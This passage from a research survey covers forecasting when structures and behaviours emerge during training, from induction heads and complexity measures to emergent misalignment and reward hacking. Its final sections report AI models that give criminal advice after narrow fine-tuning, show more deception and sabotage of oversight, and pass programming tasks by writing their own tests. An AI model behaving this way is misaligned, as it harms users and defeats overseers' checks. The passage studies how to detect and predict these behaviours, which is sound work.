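where *P*_A is the frequency and *P*_B is the reliability at which the fitted prefix-matching score reaches one half. If 10% of tokens recur, the same token has to follow about 37% of the time. If only 1% recur, it has to follow about 89% of the time.

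The total amount of repetition is not enough to predict whether induction heads form. They formed at a frequency of 10% and a reliability of 90%, but not at a frequency of 90% and a reliability of 10%, although both settings produce the same number of repeated pairs. Near the boundary, other properties of the text also matter. In another experiment, with fully artificial languages, a frequency of 10% and a reliability of 30% produced heads only when the language had both categories of similar words and the skewed word frequencies of natural language.

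The boundary found on artificial text does not carry over to real text. In the web text that Aoyama and colleagues used for their first map, about 46% of tokens recur within 1,024 tokens, with a reliability of 14%, below the 21% that the boundary requires at that frequency. Within 64 tokens, the reliability is 7%, and the boundary requires about 30%. Models trained on this text nevertheless formed induction heads at both context lengths. One likely reason is that repetition in real text is concentrated in certain passages and words, such as names, while the artificial text spreads it evenly. An average over the whole corpus would then understate how much the model can learn from the most repetitive parts. A developer can use this map to see which properties of the data matter, but not to predict whether induction heads will form on a planned dataset.

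### A sharp change from gradual parts

In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) looked for gradual changes behind the sudden formation of induction heads in small two-layer transformers. In each sequence, the network saw two images with random labels, then a third image from the same class as one of them, and had to give the matching label.

Several induction heads formed, and their contributions added up. The strongest head alone reached 98% accuracy, and so did the other heads without it. Barez and colleagues emphasise that many heads forming gradually can add up to a sharp overall improvement, but this cannot fully explain the sharpness here, because networks restricted to a single induction head still improved abruptly.

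Singh and colleagues traced the abrupt formation of induction heads to three parts of the circuit that depend on each other: recording the previous token, matching the current token to that record, and copying the answer. If the circuit's output is the product of the three parts' strengths, then parts at 10% of full strength give 0.1% of the maximum output, parts at 50% give 12.5%, and parts at 90% give 73%. The parts can therefore grow steadily while the output stays near zero and then rises sharply.

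To test this, Singh and colleagues held some parts of the circuit in their finished state from the start of training. The network learned the matching step smoothly when the other parts were fixed, and the same was true of the copying step. More image classes slowed learning of the matching step, and more labels slowed learning of the copying step. Since the network learned each part much faster in isolation, short experiments might show how a change in the data would change when the full circuit forms. However, the experimenter would already need to know the finished circuit, and the method has been tried by Singh and colleagues only on this small task.

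### What the date says about later abilities

The formula predicts when a circuit that researchers already understand will form. It helps forecast behaviour only if the circuit's formation indicates something about the model's later abilities.

Starting with an induction circuit seems to bring little lasting benefit. *What Survives the Reset* (2026) describes models that began training with an induction circuit carried over from an earlier round. After 10 million words, their perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token, was 45% lower than that of models starting from random weights. After 300 million words, it was only 1% lower. Most of the early advantage came from the induction circuit, which the other models eventually learned too.

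Researchers most often connect induction heads with few-shot learning, in which a model picks up a task from a few examples in the prompt. Literal copying cannot fully explain this ability, because a model that reads "France: Paris, Japan: Tokyo, Egypt:" has to produce "Cairo", which appears nowhere in the prompt.

*Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) identifies attention heads, now known as function vector heads, that carry a compact representation of the task. To find them, researchers average a head's output over many prompts for one task. They then insert this average into the model as it processes a prompt whose example answers they have shuffled, so that the prompt no longer demonstrates the task. If the correct answer becomes more likely, the head carries information about the task. Some, but not all, of the most influential heads were induction heads.

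In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads with function vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. Heads that score highly on one measure tend to score fairly highly on the other, so the researchers removed induction heads while sparing the top function vector heads, and vice versa. In models above a billion parameters, removing induction heads reduced few-shot accuracy only about as much as removing random heads, while removing function vector heads reduced it substantially. In the smallest model, the two kinds mattered about equally.

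Much of the disagreement with Olsson and colleagues comes from the choice of measure. In all but the smallest models, induction heads mattered more than function vector heads for the difference in loss between early and late tokens, though the gap narrowed as models got larger.

The two kinds of head also form at different times. In Pythia, Yin and Steinhardt found strong induction heads at around step 1,000, whereas function vector heads emerged at around step 16,000, or 34 billion tokens, and kept strengthening until the end of training. Yet few-shot accuracy began to rise at about the same time as induction heads appeared, and many function vector heads started out as induction heads. Yin and Steinhardt conjecture that induction heads help models develop function vector heads. If so, induction heads would be a precursor with a long lead time.

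Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) tested the connection directly in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*. They trained a one-billion-parameter model but excluded from the loss every token that an induction head could have predicted, about 32% of the text. Accuracy at repeating random sequences fell by 66%. Only one head reached a prefix-matching score above 80%, compared with 12 in an ordinary model. The induction heads also developed gradually.

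The model still learned tasks whose answers it could not copy. Its average accuracy on 34 such tasks was 19.5%, compared with 20.6% for the ordinary model. When Şahin and colleagues excluded prompts whose examples happened to include the right answer, their model did better than the ordinary model, at 22.1% against 15.1%. Both models acquired the ability at similar times. This is strong evidence that few-shot learning of this kind does not depend on the abrupt transition whose timing the formula predicts. It does not show that induction is unnecessary, because some weak copying remained, and the main comparison used one seed per model.

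The relative importance of induction heads and function vector heads also depends on the architecture. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, 2026) studied models with up to 3 billion parameters. Some began shallow and grew by duplicating their layers during training, while others passed each input through the same layers several times. Removing induction heads reduced few-shot performance more in these models than in a conventional one, though function vector heads remained important. A developer who changes the architecture would therefore have to measure again how much few-shot learning depends on induction heads, even if the heads still formed when predicted.

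## Structural measurements through pretraining and across model sizes

Researchers can tell when induction heads form because they know the circuit and have a test for it. They have neither for most of a language model's abilities, but they can still take general measurements at every checkpoint, such as the network's complexity or how many directions its representations use, and look for points where these change.

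### Stages in the complexity curve

*Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tracked the LLC, singular learning theory's measure of complexity, through the training of two small transformers. One was a language model with two attention layers and about 3 million parameters. The other had about 50,000 parameters and learned to fit linear relationships from examples in the prompt.

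They divided each run into stages by looking for plateaus in the LLC curve. After smoothing the curve lightly, they calculated its slope against the logarithm of training time and marked a boundary wherever the slope was close to zero. This step uses no information about what the network can do. They then checked which structures and behaviours had changed within each stage. For the language model, they found the following:

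| Training steps | Main change |
|---|---|
| 0–900 | The model learns which tokens tend to follow which |
| 900–6,500 | It learns common sequences of three or four tokens and starts to use each token's position |
| 6,500–8,500 | Previous-token heads start to form, and the LLC falls |
| 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads form and in-context learning improves |
| After 17,000 | No large change found |

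The heads that later made up the induction circuit began to work together in the second stage, before their attention patterns or the model's outputs changed measurably. This is a precursor, but finding it required knowing which heads to examine.

The regression network learned to use the examples in the prompt by about step 40,000. From then until step 320,000, its predictions kept improving on typical inputs but got worse on unusually large ones. Over the same period, the LLC fell markedly, and many weights in the layer that rescales the network's final activations went to zero. A developer watching the loss on typical data would have seen only improvement. They could have told from the falling LLC that something was changing, but not that the network was becoming less robust.

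Other seeds produced similar stages. However, Hoogland and colleagues looked for matching changes after drawing the boundaries, and with so many possible measurements, they were likely to find some. They also expect only large changes to produce separate plateaus. Using the method during a run would be harder, because a plateau is recognisable only once the curve has flattened, and the smoothing uses later checkpoints. Barez and colleagues write that nobody has yet shown that the LLC can predict a transition before it happens. Estimating the LLC also takes a lot of compute. Doing so for all checkpoints of the 3-million-parameter model took about 200 hours on one high-end graphics processor.

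### Measuring one attention head at a time

An LLC for the whole network does not show which part has changed. In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) narrowed the measurement by disturbing the weights of one attention head while holding the rest of the network fixed, and by measuring the resulting rise in loss on chosen kinds of text, such as computer code.

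They applied this to the 16 heads of the same small language model. The heads' curves were similar at first and then diverged. A standard clustering algorithm grouped the curves by shape, and the groups matched the heads' functions, which the researchers had identified separately. In the second layer, heads that follow a simple rule, such as induction, had low values. Heads that memorise common token sequences had higher values, and the more sequences a head had memorised, the higher its value tended to be.

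The two induction heads ended training with almost the same value on ordinary text, but one had a much higher value on code. Wang and colleagues predicted that this head had specialised in patterns common in code. When they removed each head in turn, the predictions that worsened most without this one did tend to involve punctuation and special characters. They had found a difference in function through the measurement, without knowing beforehand to look for it.

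Wang and colleagues grouped complete curves, but a forecaster would need to identify a head's future role from the early part of its curve. Wang and colleagues caution that the estimator assumes the network has settled at a minimum of the loss, which is unlikely midway through training. They trust the order of the estimates more than their values.

### Five measures compared

*Anatomy of Capability Emergence* (Billa, 2026) tested whether such measurements change before behaviour does. Billa trained transformers of five sizes, from 405,000 to 85 million parameters, on eight tasks at once: copying, reversing, comparing numbers, parity, addition, modular arithmetic, sorting and multiplication. Each task had three levels of difficulty, which gave 24 abilities per model and 120 across the five models. An ability counted as present once accuracy stayed above 10% for five consecutive checkpoints.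 Billa estimates that the 120 cases amount to only about 40 independent observations, because levels of the same task and models of similar size behave alike.

The most promising measure was representation rank, the effective number of directions in which a network's final-layer representations vary on a given task. It is 2 if they vary equally in two directions and not at all in the others. To find out which came first, Billa shifted the curve of changes in each measure against the curve of changes in behaviour until the two matched best. The results were:

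| Measure | Share of cases in which it changed before behaviour |
|---|---|
| Representation rank, hard tasks only | 75–100%, depending on model size |
| Representation rank, all tasks, smallest model | 86% |
| Diversity of the loss's slope across examples (Fisher rank) | about 62% |
| Diversity of the loss's slope across batches | about 50% |
| Curvature of the loss | 17% |
| LLC | 0 of 24 |

The LLC changed at the same checkpoint as behaviour in 23 cases and later in one. Curvature mostly lagged behind behaviour.

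The figures in the table are not fully comparable. Those for hard tasks cover four model sizes with four hard tasks each, so 75% means three tasks out of four. For the 25-million-parameter model, Billa gives 75% for hard tasks but 25% for all eight tasks. These cannot both be right, because three successes out of eight is at least 37.5%. Billa seems to have estimated the LLC only on the smallest model, and the curvature figure appears to come from Pythia language models, which were trained on different data.

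The experiment also could not measure false alarms, because every model eventually learned every task. This matters especially for representation rank, which collapsed within the first 200 steps on every task in every model. An alarm based on that collapse would go off in any run, whether or not the ability later appeared.

### Ranking tasks and timing them

The value of representation rank at its early low point correlated with the order in which a model learned the tasks, with a coefficient between 0.57 and 0.90. This correlation is much less useful for forecasting than it looks. Models usually learned the four easy tasks within 1,000 steps, while the four hard ones mostly took thousands or tens of thousands. The eight tasks form 28 pairs, of which 16 contain one easy and one hard task. A measure that only separated easy tasks from hard ones would order those 16 pairs correctly and, by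 guessing, about half of the other 12. It would be right on about 79% of pairs without any information about timing within either group.

Billa checked the easy and hard tasks separately. Early rank put 88% of the pairs with one easy and one hard task in the right order, but anyone who knew the tasks could have told the easy ones from the hard ones. Among hard tasks, it ordered 78% of pairs correctly, mainly because sorting was clearly the easiest and multiplication the hardest. Among easy tasks, it ordered only 27% correctly, which is worse than guessing.

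A harder test is whether the measure can predict a change in order between model sizes. These are the steps at which the models learned two tasks of medium difficulty:

| Parameters | Two-digit addition | Modular arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| 405,000 | 6,000 | 8,000 |
| 1.8 million | 8,500 | 6,000 |
| 7.4 million | 7,000 | 4,500 |
| 25 million | 6,000 | 3,000 |
| 85 million | 5,500 | 2,500 |

The smallest model learned addition first, and all the larger ones learned modular arithmetic first. For pairs of tasks that changed order like this, early rank predicted the direction of the change only 26% of the time. One likely reason is that the measure barely depends on model size for some tasks. On modular arithmetic, it fell to about 2 at every size, probably because the task can be represented on a circle, as in the rotation method that Nanda and colleagues found. A measure that stays constant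 across model sizes may describe the task well, but it can't explain why a larger model learns tasks in a different order.

Billa also applied the measure to Pythia models with 160 million, 410 million and 2.8 billion parameters. The early collapse occurred in the two smaller models, and the same kinds of text had the highest rank in both. But rank was not a reliable signal for individual abilities. In the 160-million model, rank changed after behaviour did, and in the 410-million model the results were mixed. In the 2.8-billion model, rank on arithmetic prompts showed no distinctive change around step 65,000, when Billa expected arithmetic to improve abruptly.

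Billa suggests this is because the algorithmic models trained on exactly the kinds of question used to measure them, whereas Pythia learned from general text with no boundaries between tasks. Pythia may use the same representations for grammar, facts and arithmetic, so a change in them may not be specific to any one ability. The test sets were also small, with only 16 prompts for in-context learning, so noise may have hidden a real signal. Either problem would affect a developer trying to monitor a particular ability in a language model.

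### Reconciling the two studies

Billa contrasts the result for the local learning coefficient (LLC) with that of Hoogland and colleagues, who in Billa's account found that the LLC changes before behaviour. Hoogland and colleagues make a weaker claim, that stages in the LLC curve coincide with changes in structure and behaviour. Those stages last from hundreds to thousands of steps, while Billa compared the curves at individual checkpoints, 100 to 2,000 steps apart. Billa found no case among 24 in which the LLC changed first, which is compatible with the LLC and behaviour changing together.

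Billa suggests that training on many tasks at once may remove a lead that exists when a network learns only one. This explanation fits the regression network but not the language model, which learned many skills at once from varied text. The size of the changes may matter more. Induction improves predictions across much of the text, while each of Billa's 24 abilities concerns about 4% of the training examples. Training on the other tasks may keep altering the network's weights and obscure a small early change related to one task.

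The two studies also used different settings for the LLC estimator. A weight on which the loss exerts no force typically wanders about 1/√γ from its starting value, where γ is the strength of the pull back towards that value. Hoogland and colleagues report a γ of about 100 for their language model, which gives a distance of 0.1. Billa used 10,000, which gives 0.01. Billa therefore examined a neighbourhood about ten times narrower in each such direction and could have missed features of the loss further away. Repeated estimates with Billa's settings agreed closely, but that does not show that other settings would give the same timing. Running both sets of settings on the same checkpoints would be a straightforward test.

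### Grammatical attention before grammatical ability

A measurement designed for one kind of ability has given a clearer early signal. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2023) studied BERT, an older language model that learns to fill in hidden words. Some of its attention heads specialise in grammatical relations. If "nests" is hidden in the phrase "builds ugly nests", one head might attend to the adjective "ugly" and another to the verb "builds". The researchers measured how well the attention weights alone recovered the grammatical links in a sentence. They tested grammatical ability with pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, and counted an answer as correct if the model gave the grammatical sentence a higher score.

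The loss dropped steeply between about steps 20,000 and 30,000. During this drop, grammatical attention rose abruptly and then, soon afterwards, performance on the sentence pairs began to rise sharply. The order was the same in all three seeds, and the jumps remained when Chen and colleagues used continuous metrics. Two measures of complexity fell for most of training but rose between the two jumps, which is another parallel with the LLC work.

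To find out whether the ability depended on the attention pattern, the researchers added a penalty to the loss whenever the model attended strongly to grammatically related words. With the penalty, neither grammatical attention nor the more complex grammatical abilities developed. This is much better evidence of dependence than the order of events alone. But the penalty also discouraged the model from using the words most relevant to each prediction, so it may have blocked the ability more directly than by preventing heads from specialising.

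In further experiments, rewarding grammatical attention throughout training helped at first but produced a worse model later. Suppressing it for the first 3,000 steps produced a better model at step 100,000, although the advantage was no longer significant after further training. Chen and colleagues think that grammatical attention competes with another useful strategy, which the model learns around step 6,000 when they suppress the attention. Ending the suppression around that step gave the worst results. A structure that one ability requires can therefore hold back others if it forms too early.

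A forecaster would get at most about 10,000 steps of warning in a run designed to last a million. Detecting the first jump uses up some of that warning, because the researchers located each jump by comparing the slopes before and after it. With a 5,000-step window, one of their examples, they could confirm a jump only 5,000 steps later. Chen and colleagues also note that differences in grammatical attention between seeds did not correlate with differences in ability. The appearance of grammatical attention may signal that grammatical ability is coming, but its strength does not show how good the model will be.

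### What persists across seeds and sizes

To forecast across scales, researchers need structures that recur in models of different sizes, preferably in the same order. The title of *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024), by Tigges and colleagues, states the optimistic conclusion. If this holds, a developer could study a mechanism in a small model and expect the analysis to apply to a large one, but would still need a separate rule to predict when the mechanism forms. In Billa's models, even the order changed, with addition and modular arithmetic swapping places between the two smallest sizes.

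*PolyPythias* (2025) provides better evidence on the effect of random seeds. It added 45 training runs to the Pythia family, for a total of ten seeds at each of five sizes. Test performance, internal representations and how parameters changed during training were largely stable across runs, with some exceptions. According to Barez and colleagues, abilities generally appeared at similar stages of training, but a few runs differed substantially.

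Those exceptions matter to a developer who can afford only one large run, and ten seeds are too few to measure how common they are. If all ten runs at one size behaved normally, the true share of abnormal runs could still be as high as 26%, because at that rate all ten would be normal about 5% of the time. Zhao and colleagues used 80 or more runs per setting and found distinct groups of outcomes that ten runs might have missed.

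Comparisons across sizes have even less data. The LLC studies of language models and Chen and colleagues' main experiments each used a single size. *PolyPythias* and Billa's main experiment each used five. A power law has two constants, so fitting one to three sizes leaves only one measurement to check the fit, and a sharp bend between two sizes would be impossible to locate. The formula for induction heads avoids this problem only because their timing barely depends on model size.

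### A claimed transition in legal reasoning

*The Geometry of Thought* (Anderson, 2026) makes the bolder claim that legal reasoning is reorganised between 8 and 70 billion parameters, while mathematical reasoning is not. Anderson gave legal, scientific, mathematical and programming problems to two Llama models and recorded their final-layer activations. One measurement was the number of directions needed to account for 95% of the variation between problems. For law, this number fell from 501 in the smaller model to 274 in the larger one, while for mathematics it was 501 in both. It barely changed for science, from 237 to 235, and fell by about 20% for code.

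Two models are not enough to establish a transition as size increases, because a gradual decline would give the same two numbers as a sharp drop. The models also come from different releases, the smaller from Llama 3 and the larger from Llama 3.1, and both had gone through instruction training. The change in law might come from that training or from the newer release.

Anderson calculated this number from the activations at the last token of each prompt, before the model had written any reasoning. It measures how varied the model's starting points are, so the fall from 501 to 274 is not direct evidence that the reasoning changed. However, a separate measure, of how similar the overall direction from the first to the last activation was across problems, rose for law from 0.72 to 0.94. The value of 501 also appears in three of the eight combinations of subject and model, which would be a strange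 coincidence unless the calculation had a ceiling. If it did, mathematics could have changed without affecting the number. Comparing subjects is also difficult, because Anderson used 164 programming problems but thousands of legal and mathematical ones, and 164 points can vary in at most 163 directions.

Anderson calls a plot of two such measurements a phase diagram, but like the chart by Song and colleagues, it has no axis that a developer can set. To support the claim convincingly, researchers would need to train several models from one family in the same way and find the change between the same two sizes when they repeated the runs.

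### Choosing data to change the structure

If researchers understand how data determine structure, they should be able to choose data that produce the structure they want. *Patterning* attempts this using susceptibilities, which estimate how a measurement of the network would respond to a small change in its training data. The term comes from physics, where magnetic susceptibility describes how strongly a material responds to a magnetic field. For one attention head and one token of text, the calculation works as follows:

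1. Hold the rest of the network fixed and sample many slightly altered versions of the head, as in estimating its LLC.
2. For each version, record the average loss on all text and the loss on the chosen token.
3. Calculate how the average loss varies together with the difference between the token's loss and the average. The susceptibility is minus this covariance.

A strongly negative value means that disturbing the head harms the prediction of this token more than it harms predictions in general. Repeating the calculation for many heads and tokens gives a table, χ, that relates small changes in data to small changes in structure:

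change in structure ≈ χ × change in data

*Patterning* uses the relation in reverse, to calculate what change in the data would produce a wanted change in the measurements. In an invented example, giving text A 1% more weight raises a structural measurement by 3 units, and doing the same for text B lowers it by 1. To raise the measurement by 10 units with the smallest overall change in the data, a developer would give A 3% more weight and B 1% less, since 3 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 10. With many measurements, the same calculation uses a generalised inverse of χ.

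The first test used the 3-million-parameter language model from the LLC studies. One pattern in the table linked the induction circuit to tokens in repeated phrases. The researchers trained new models in which these tokens had zero, one, two or four times their usual weight in the loss, with four runs for each setting. At zero, induction heads almost never formed. At two and four, they formed earlier and more strongly, and at four, models often had three induction heads instead of the usual one or two. This confirms the predicted direction, but the test was fairly easy, because anyone who knows how induction works would expect the same result. Şahin and colleagues had already weakened induction heads in a similar way without using susceptibilities.

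In a more demanding test, small transformers had to decide whether a sequence of brackets was correctly formed. The training data fitted both a nesting rule, which requires every bracket to close in the right order, and a counting rule, which requires only equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The researchers left out of the training data all sequences on which the rules disagree, such as ")(", which has equal numbers but is not correctly nested. On these sequences, networks trained on the original data gave the nesting rule's answer 31% of the time on average, and most networks followed the counting rule.

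They measured susceptibilities in networks that had learned each rule, then added training sequences that should raise one solution's LLC more than the other's. Both rules gave the same answers on all the added sequences, so they did not directly favour either rule. With data meant to make nesting more complex, all 100 new networks learned the counting rule. With data meant to make counting more complex, average accuracy under the nesting rule rose from 31% to 50%.

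The second dataset was meant to raise the LLC of the counting solution. It worked, but by lowering the LLC of both solutions, and that of the nesting solution much more. The relation between data and structure is exact only for very small changes, and adding a new type of sequence may have been too large a change. A forecaster using the table would have been right about which way behaviour would shift but wrong about how the complexity of the solutions would change.

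*Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to two simulated physical systems. In one, a transformer with 15 million parameters learned to generate grids whose filled squares form a connected path from bottom to top. The researchers could vary how densely the squares were filled. A susceptibility restricted to squares that had to be filled to complete the path indicated that sparser grids would teach this skill faster. New models did learn it faster when given more sparse grids, and more slowly when given more dense grids. The loss and the size of its slope did not predict this as clearly. The susceptibility for all squares did not pick out the skill, so the researchers had to know which squares mattered.

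In the other system, a transformer learned to predict the motion of colliding particles. The susceptibility of its attention heads to collisions changed sign just as its errors on colliding particles fell rapidly. Like the LLC in Billa's experiment, the susceptibility changed at the same time as the ability, so it gave no early warning. Hitchcock and colleagues did not systematically test how much their results depended on the sampler's settings.

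These interventions test a map more severely than matching past events does. If a map indicates that certain data favour one structure, researchers can supply those data and see whether the structure forms. In both the bracket and grid experiments, the behaviour shifted as predicted. These experiments tested the map's local slope, which is the direction in which changing the data shifts networks close to those already trained. Susceptibilities do not show how far the data must change before a new solution replaces the current one, or reveal a solution that no available network has reached. They also remain untested across scales, since none of these experiments used susceptibilities from a small model to choose data for a larger one.

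## Abrupt changes in behaviour during fine-tuning

In the bracket experiment, networks that did equally well on their training data followed different rules on new sequences. Fine-tuning can similarly affect a language model's dispositions, such as how readily it gives harmful advice or cheats for a reward.

### Bad answers in one subject, bad behaviour in others

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests paired with insecure code. The model then began to praise dictators and recommend crimes when asked about topics unrelated to programming. This spread of bad behaviour from narrow training to unrelated settings is called emergent misalignment. "Emergent" here refers to the unexpected spread, not to model size. When the researchers presented the same code as material for a security course, the effect largely disappeared.

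The rate of misaligned answers depends on the questions. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, notes that Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions, but 6% on 48 questions they had fixed in advance.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) produced the same effect by training models on incorrect advice about health, law, car maintenance and five other subjects. After training on bad car advice, GPT-4o suggested a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme when asked for quick ways to make money. Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers had a similar effect on o3-mini, a reasoning model.

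### When the behaviour changes

In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner and colleagues looked for a transition. They fine-tuned models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and encouragement of extreme sports. They trained only an adapter, a small set of added weights, and left the original weights unchanged. Their smallest adapter was a pair of vectors in one layer. It uses the first vector to measure how strongly a pattern is present in the model's activations, and pushes the activations in the direction of the second. Everything the model learns has to act through that one direction, which makes the learning easy to track.

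The direction rotated abruptly during training, but the rotation gave no warning because behaviour changed sharply at the same time. According to Wang and colleagues, Turner's group studied models with as few as 0.5 billion parameters, and models with 14 billion could give misaligned answers 40% of the time while remaining 99% coherent.

Arnold and Lörch (2025), in *Decomposing Behavioral Phase Transitions in LLMs*, instead tracked how the distribution of models' answers changed during fine-tuning. They had another language model score the answers for properties described in plain English, such as alignment and verbosity. They used these scores as order parameters for behaviour and calculated how much of the total change each one accounted for. The behaviour changed after the peak in the gradient norm, which measures how steep the loss is at the current weights. The peak might therefore give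 a short warning, but harmless fine-tuning could also produce one.

The change may not always be abrupt. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two 32-billion-parameter Qwen models and Microsoft's Phi-4 on several kinds of bad data. In most cases, misalignment increased gradually as the training loss fell, with some fluctuations. The two findings are compatible if the loss drops quickly, because misalignment that rises gradually as loss falls can then look like a jump when plotted against training steps.

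### Persona features and persona vectors

Wang and colleagues attribute the spread to characters that a model learns to imitate from its pretraining text. A malicious or reckless character is more likely to give bad advice, so strengthening such a character is an easy way for training to reduce the loss. The model then also shows that character's other habits.

To find these characters inside GPT-4o, they used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into many features, of which only a few are active at a time. The search worked as follows:

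1. Measure how active each of 2.1 million features is on a set of test prompts, before and after fine-tuning on bad data.
2. Keep the 1,000 candidates whose activity increased most.
3. Add each feature's direction to the original model's activations to see whether the model becomes misaligned, and subtract it from the fine-tuned models' activations to see whether they recover.

Of the ten features that stood out, the strongest was the "toxic persona" feature, which responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. Its increase after fine-tuning perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones across the subjects tested. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar method to four openly available models. Strengthening single features produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and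 weakening them returned misaligned models almost to normal.

Wang and colleagues also varied the share of bad examples in a dataset of 6,000. Misalignment appeared when 25% of the health advice was subtly wrong, but insecure code had to make up 75% of the data to cause even mild misalignment. In both cases, the toxic persona feature became noticeably more active at 5% bad examples, when the misalignment score was still zero.

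The feature gives an early signal as the share of bad training data increases, but this does not show that it rises before behaviour changes within a run. For a developer who plans to train on data with 5% bad examples, the rise could be a false alarm, since the model trained on that mix scored zero on the misalignment test. But the test may have missed misaligned behaviour. The feature also rose in a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks, and that model scored zero for misalignment too, yet showed more deception and more sabotage of oversight on other tests.

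Persona vectors are a simpler way to track a trait. Researchers collect a model's activations when it displays a trait, such as sycophancy, and when it does not. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the vector is the difference between the two averages, and that a written description of the trait is enough to generate it automatically. Barez and colleagues report that movement along the vector during fine-tuning correlates strongly with changes in the trait. Measuring training examples against the vector beforehand can also flag those likely to induce the trait. Researchers don't need a misaligned model to start from, as they do with the persona features, but they still have to name the trait they are worried about.

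### Warnings of reward hacking during a run

Reward hacking is when a model earns a high reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. *When RLHF Fails* (Abahana, 2026) describes an attempt to predict it in models about the size of GPT-2. During training, a reward model, which stands in for human preferences, scored the answers. Abahana compared answers to the same prompt at successive checkpoints and counted it as reward hacking when the reward model's score rose while a separate AI judge's score fell.

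A statistical model then used measurements from the earlier checkpoint to predict which answers would show reward hacking at the next one. The measurements included the scores, the reward model's uncertainty, how far the trained model had drifted from its starting point, and the length and repetitiveness of its answers. The predictor's ROC-AUC was 0.82, which means it gives a random case of reward hacking a higher risk than a random other case 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

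Reward hacking made up only 6.6% of the 576 test cases, or about 38. The reported precision and recall imply that the predictor caught 30 of these but also raised about 150 false alarms. The 82% figure is therefore not the share of alarms that were correct, which was about 17%. Abahana recommends using the predictor to choose which answers to review, not to certify that a model is safe.

Part of this success may also come from ordinary fluctuation in the scores. The predicted risk was higher when the judge's previous score was high and the reward model's was low. Unusually high scores tend to fall at the next measurement and unusually low ones tend to rise, and a falling judge score with a rising reward model score counts as reward hacking. The training and test cases also came from the same prompts and runs, so the result is weak evidence about new runs and even weaker evidence about larger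 models.

Reward hacking can also develop in stages. *What Makes a Medical Checker Trainable?* (2026) describes a model trained to answer medical questions with rewards from an automatic checker. With a strong reward signal, the reward levelled off at about step 50. Answers became much shorter at about step 60, the model began to avoid searching for evidence at about step 110, and words from other languages appeared at about step 140. With a weaker signal, none of this happened. The levelling-off might be an early sign of the later changes, but rewards also level off in successful training.

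### Signals available before fine-tuning starts

If fine-tuning strengthens characters the model already contains, researchers should be able to find those characters before fine-tuning begins. Nadaf looked for them in a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters. The model read the same answers after an instruction describing the speaker as reckless and again after one describing the speaker as cautious. The differences in its activations pointed in similar directions across four unrelated subjects. Removing these directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions had no effect. However, the model also failed to learn the narrow behaviour in the training data, so the intervention may have blocked that learning as well as its generalisation.

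Nadaf then calculated how the first training step would change the model's preference for a misaligned answer over an aligned one on each test question. The results correlated at 0.77 to 0.80 with the changes measured up to step 375. This forecasts changes well ahead within a run, but it mostly predicts which questions are easily affected, not whether a dataset is dangerous. A first step on harmless conversations pushed the model towards misaligned answers more directly than a first step on insecure code did. By the end of training, models fine-tuned on the insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, less often than models fine-tuned on the same code presented as educational (4.5% to 8.0%).

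Zhang and colleagues also used activations recorded before fine-tuning to predict how well aligned the model's answers to different questions would be afterwards. The activations explained 20% to 50% of the variation between questions. Zhang and colleagues point out that these activations cannot be the whole explanation, because different training data produce different patterns of misalignment in the same starting model.

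In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) tried to predict whether a particular dataset will make a particular model worse, which is the question a developer is more likely to ask. They fine-tuned 17 models on 32 datasets and tested for 16 kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and sycophancy. In their forecaster, an AI system reads the training data and rates how strongly and broadly it encourages misbehaviour. The forecaster combines these ratings with how often each kind of behaviour usually appears and how often the model already shows it.

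They fitted their forecaster to 12 models, then tested it on new datasets and the five most capable models, where its ROC-AUC was 0.80. Bad behaviour increased in about 22% of the test cases, so always predicting a 22% probability would give a Brier score of about 0.17. Their forecaster scored 0.134, a moderate improvement. The outcomes came from multiple-choice questions, which may not reflect how a model behaves in conversation.

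This success depends little on the models' internals. The forecaster uses the data and the models' answers, and Chen and colleagues found that the choice of dataset mattered more than the choice of model. The test also goes from weaker to stronger models rather than from smaller to larger ones, and one of the five strongest has only 9 billion parameters.

### Forecasting a larger model

The clearest forecast across model sizes also relies on behaviour. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) studied models that learned to program by reinforcement learning. In one version of the task, a loophole let a model write its own tests and pass them without solving the problem. The paper defined the onset of reward hacking as the first training step at which at least half of the answers exploited the loophole.

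Their simulator keeps three probabilities for each programming problem: that the model solves it, cheats, or does neither. At each simulated step, it draws answers at random and strengthens the behaviours that earned above-average rewards. It also uses real training runs to estimate how cheating on one problem affects the others. Random draws matter because training cannot reinforce a cheat that the model never tries. If the model cheats in 2% of its answers, a set of 16 has a 28% chance of containing at least one cheat, and a set of 64 has a 73% chance. In the experiments, cheating tended to start earlier when more answers were drawn per problem.

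Deng and colleagues fitted the simulator to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model and used it to predict the onset in a 4-billion-parameter model under eight training plans not used in the fitting. The predicted median onset was off by 11.3% on average. Predictions from five real runs of the larger model were off by 23.5%, because runs with identical settings differed so much. The researchers also used the simulator to help choose orders of training problems that delayed the onset by 97% on average compared with four standard orders.

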